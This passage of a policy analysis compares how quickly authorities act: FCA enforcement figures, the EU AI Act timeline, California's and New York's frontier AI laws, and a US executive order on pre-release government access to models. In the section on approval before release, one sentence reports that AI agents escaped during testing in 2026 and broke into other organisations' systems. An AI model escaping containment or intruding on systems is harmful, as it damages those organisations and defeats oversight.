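Critics of faster enforcement worry that it favours easy cases, and these made up most of the FCA's final notices in 2025/26. Of the 616 it issued, 586 came from the team that checks whether firms meet basic conditions, such as paying their fees and sending in their returns. Its enforcement investigators issued the other 30. A target for the number of notices, or for their average speed, would give managers a reason to put more people on unpaid fees. The SEC's Fort Worth office faced a similar incentive when it passed over the Stanford case for quicker ones.

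Deadlines can also narrow an investigation. An authority with 15 months to produce a draft might investigate one user's complaint about a missing file but not how the company treats all its users. The new EU regulation also lets authorities close some complaints once they have evidence that the company has stopped the alleged breach. The complainant has four weeks to object. This suits a person who only wants their data, but it could let a company avoid a ruling by fixing each problem when someone complains.

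Deadline rules usually allow extensions, so that an authority can keep a difficult case without breaking the rules. Extensions work only if someone outside the investigation has to approve them. The SEC's rule meets this condition for the second extension, which the commissioners must approve. The European rule is weaker because the lead authority must consider other authorities' objections but can then extend its own deadline. Publishing results by case type and the year each case was opened would help show whether an authority was neglecting its hardest cases.

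Wrongful restrictions raise a harder problem, because some mistakes are unavoidable. Suppose a product does $3 million of harm a month if an authority's suspicion is right, and a ban costs customers and the company $1 million a month if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the suspicion is right, a ban is worthwhile when

p × $3 million > (1 − p) × $1 million

This is true whenever p is above 25 percent. An authority that banned products just above that threshold would be making the right decision each time, yet almost three-quarters of the products it banned would be harmless.

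A prompt hearing limits the cost of these mistakes. A mistaken ban costs $1 million if the authority corrects it after one month, but $24 million if the correction takes two years. The 14-day limit on US restraining orders and the FCA's duty to consider objections both serve to limit this cost. The European Commission prefers to hear the company before acting, which prevents more mistakes but leaves people unprotected for longer when the suspicion is right.

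Compensation would be another safeguard, but authorities rarely have to pay it. A private company that asks a US court for a restraining order normally has to put up money in case the order proves wrongful, but federal agencies are exempt. British courts don't usually require the FCA to promise compensation either. DEBT Box recovered its legal costs because the SEC had misled the court, but a company harmed by an honest mistake would probably have recovered nothing. The freeze on DEBT Box lasted about ten weeks, slightly longer than the average gap between OpenAI's recent flagship models, so a wrongful order of that length could take up most of the time that a product is an AI developer's newest model.

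## How long rules made in advance take

The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. That five-year wait was longer than the median time, including time in court, for cases the FCA closed in 2025/26. But legislators write a rule once, and an authority can then apply it quickly to many companies. The FCA, for example, decides almost all licence applications within its legal limit of 6 or 12 months.

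### Five years for the AI Act

The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | |
| Council and Parliament agree on a text | 9 December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
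| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products such as toys apply | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 7 years 3 months |

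Writing the Act took 39 of the 63 months up to August 2026. The other 24 gave companies time to prepare and the Commission time to build an enforcement staff. During the last 12 of those 24 months, developers of general-purpose models had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that its AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers of the most advanced models. OpenAI released six flagship models during the same 12 months.

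The AI Office still prefers dialogue. If that fails, it can now demand information or access to a model, order the developer to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn.

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these systems, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. The law was finished, but companies still lacked the detail they needed to follow it. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems.

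The same amendment also shows that legislators can act faster when a bill is already in progress. They added a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent, which applied from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the Grok images appeared. Malaysia had restricted Grok within 18 days, but its restriction covered only that system and only in Malaysia. The EU ban covers any system that can foreseeably produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards.

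### A narrower law in California

California was much quicker with SB 53, its law on frontier AI. According to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a senator introduced the bill on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September, 265 days later. It took effect 94 days after that, on 1 January 2026.

As with investigations, how long a rule takes depends on when the count starts. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces SB 53 back to SB 1047, a more sweeping bill that the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. California took almost two years, counting from the introduction of that first bill.

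California's final law also requires less than some legislators had wanted. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. The final law requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), but they don't have to wait for permission to release a model.

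New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the law doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill was too vague and signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the state's financial regulator can still write more detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

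### Applying a rule that already exists

A licensing authority decides applications repeatedly, and each decision takes much less time than making a rule. The FCA decided 98 percent of new firms' applications on time in 2025/26, up from 96.6 percent the year before. The limit is six months for a complete application and twelve for an incomplete one, according to the FCA's detailed figures. For payment firms, the limit for a complete application is three months. The FCA missed its deadlines for payment firms in 2 of 31 cases.

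These percentages don't measure how long applicants typically wait, since a decision after two weeks counts the same as one on the last day allowed. They also leave out the time firms spend preparing applications. The FCA attributes its improvement partly to more contact with firms before they apply, so some of the work may have moved to that earlier stage.

Licensing decisions probably meet their deadlines more often than investigations do because the applicant wants a decision. A new firm hands over its documents willingly and can't open until the FCA has finished. A company under investigation can often keep trading, and each month of delay may save it money.

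Six months would still be a long wait for an AI model. If each flagship needed its own licence and the authority took the full six months, OpenAI would finish two newer models before it could release the first. If the authority could review several models at once, it would delay each one by six months but not reduce the number released. If it could review only one at a time, the queue would keep growing.

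The FCA avoids most of this problem by licensing firms instead of individual products. A firm applies again only if it wants to change what its licence allows. An AI authority could license developers in the same way and examine a new model only when it differed greatly from the last, but someone would have to decide which differences were large enough to require an examination.

### When a slow rule is worth writing

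Suppose harmful products appear at a steady rate over the ten years after legislators propose a rule, and the rule takes five years to come into force. Without the rule, the authority takes four years to restrict each product. Products that appear in the first year still do harm for four years, because the authority finishes its case before the rule takes effect. The rule shortens the harm from products that appear in the next four years and keeps later ones from reaching the public. Across all the products, the average duration of harm falls from 4 years to 1.2.

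If the rule covers only half of the harms, the average is 2.6 years, still a large improvement. But if the authority can restrict each product within three weeks, a rule that covers every harm saves only about a week and a half per product. A slow rule is therefore most valuable to an authority that lacks emergency powers. These figures are for companies that obey, and they don't include the burden of making harmless products wait for approval.

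### Thirty days of government access

The US government took a quicker route than legislation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process for advanced models:

1. The government tests a model's hacking ability with a classified method, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
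2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The order sets no date for public release, so a model could in principle stay with the trusted partners indefinitely. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports of a 30-day review before public release were therefore mistaken.

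BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Ninety days is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's flagship models, and 30 days is less than half that gap.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August, roughly on schedule, but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in mid-October that outsiders didn't know which models it covered. Officials can easily revise an unpublished framework as models change, but companies that haven't seen it can't prepare for it.

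The government began to influence model releases before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch, and the public got the model the next day, after a 13-day delay.

### Does this amount to licensing?

The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Adam Conner, argues that later events have made the word "voluntary" meaningless. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Conner sees this as an implicit threat to every other developer, and he argues that OpenAI's decision two weeks later to hold back GPT-5.6 shows the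 threat worked.

Others reached the same conclusion in June, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

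The article in Just Security instead describes the order as voluntary self-regulation, because the order cites no statute that would allow mandatory permits, and courts would quickly block a permit system without one. Large developers may join anyway, since trusted partner status could protect them from smaller competitors. This account of the order's text is convincing, but it doesn't address the export controls, which are legally binding.

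A developer has no general legal duty to obtain permission, yet OpenAI waited for it. A firm applying to the FCA for an ordinary licence knows its deadline and can challenge a refusal at a tribunal, whereas OpenAI had no published deadline or standard. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. The known evidence for a licensing system comes mostly from two companies in a single month.

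### The case for approval before release

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most powerful models. In September 2026 they were pressing for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). An OpenAI executive has called for mandatory evaluations, arguing that no single lab should decide alone, though such evaluations would not necessarily give the government a veto.

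Prior approval makes most sense for harm that nobody can undo, such as the misuse of published model weights. Shavell's conditions also support it, because no developer could pay for the worst outcomes.

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, objects that an administration able to delay a developer's revenue could demand concessions, including limits on speech. Conner also worries about abuse, but he wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

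Approval before release can also come at the wrong moment. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 escaped during testing, so requiring a licence to sell the finished model would not have stopped them. An approval process would have to cover training and testing to prevent such incidents. Reviewers can also miss faults that become obvious once thousands of people use a product.

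Finally, an authority has to enforce the conditions of a licence. The FCA cancelled 1,264 firms' authorisations in 2025/26, but Stanford's company was registered with the SEC throughout its fraud. The AI Office has few people for the same task. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that enforcement also depends on national governments funding their own authorities.

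Supporters of licensing have a good answer to this last objection, which is that the authority can suspend a licence quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

### The case for penalties afterwards

Opponents of advance rules argue that legislators can only guess which dangers will matter. The AI Act's history partly supports this argument. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Legislators added such duties before the Act passed, but a law passed more quickly might have left them out.

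The White House partly takes this side. In its order, it rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This approach punishes people who misuse a model but leaves developers free to choose their own precautions. It does little about harm that a model causes when no user has committed a crime.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed holding AI developers strictly liable, with punitive damages when a system causes a small injury that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money. This addresses part of the objection that a bankrupt company can't compensate anyone, but it works only if a smaller accident comes first and a court decides the case in time. The years of appeals over Clearview and ChatGPT are discouraging so far.

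Industry self-regulation might fill some of the gap. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as in many ways a positive step but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Companies can adopt such commitments in weeks, but authorities cannot enforce them if they are only morally binding.

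### Required plans and later penalties

California's law combines the two approaches by requiring developers to publish a safety plan in advance and letting the state penalise them afterwards. Senators have discussed federal versions. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes proposed disclosure rules that the FTC would enforce. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports talks on a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

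A required plan should make later cases easier to prove. If a developer promises to test every model for its ability to design pathogens and then skips the test, the authority only has to show what the developer promised and what it did. Without the plan, the authority might have to show that a reasonable developer would have run the test, which could take years of expert argument. The plan can also change as models do, without a new law.

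But a developer that writes its own plan has a reason to promise little, and a cautious rival that promises more exposes itself to more penalties. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting minimum contents for the plans or requiring outside audits, though they then have to guess what the audits should cover. Combining the approaches also adds their delays together, because legislators first have to pass the law and the authority still has to investigate each breach. If the FTC got the job, it would have to work with a reduced staff.

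Congress had not completed the first stage by the autumn. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked a separate bill from Senator Mark Warner.
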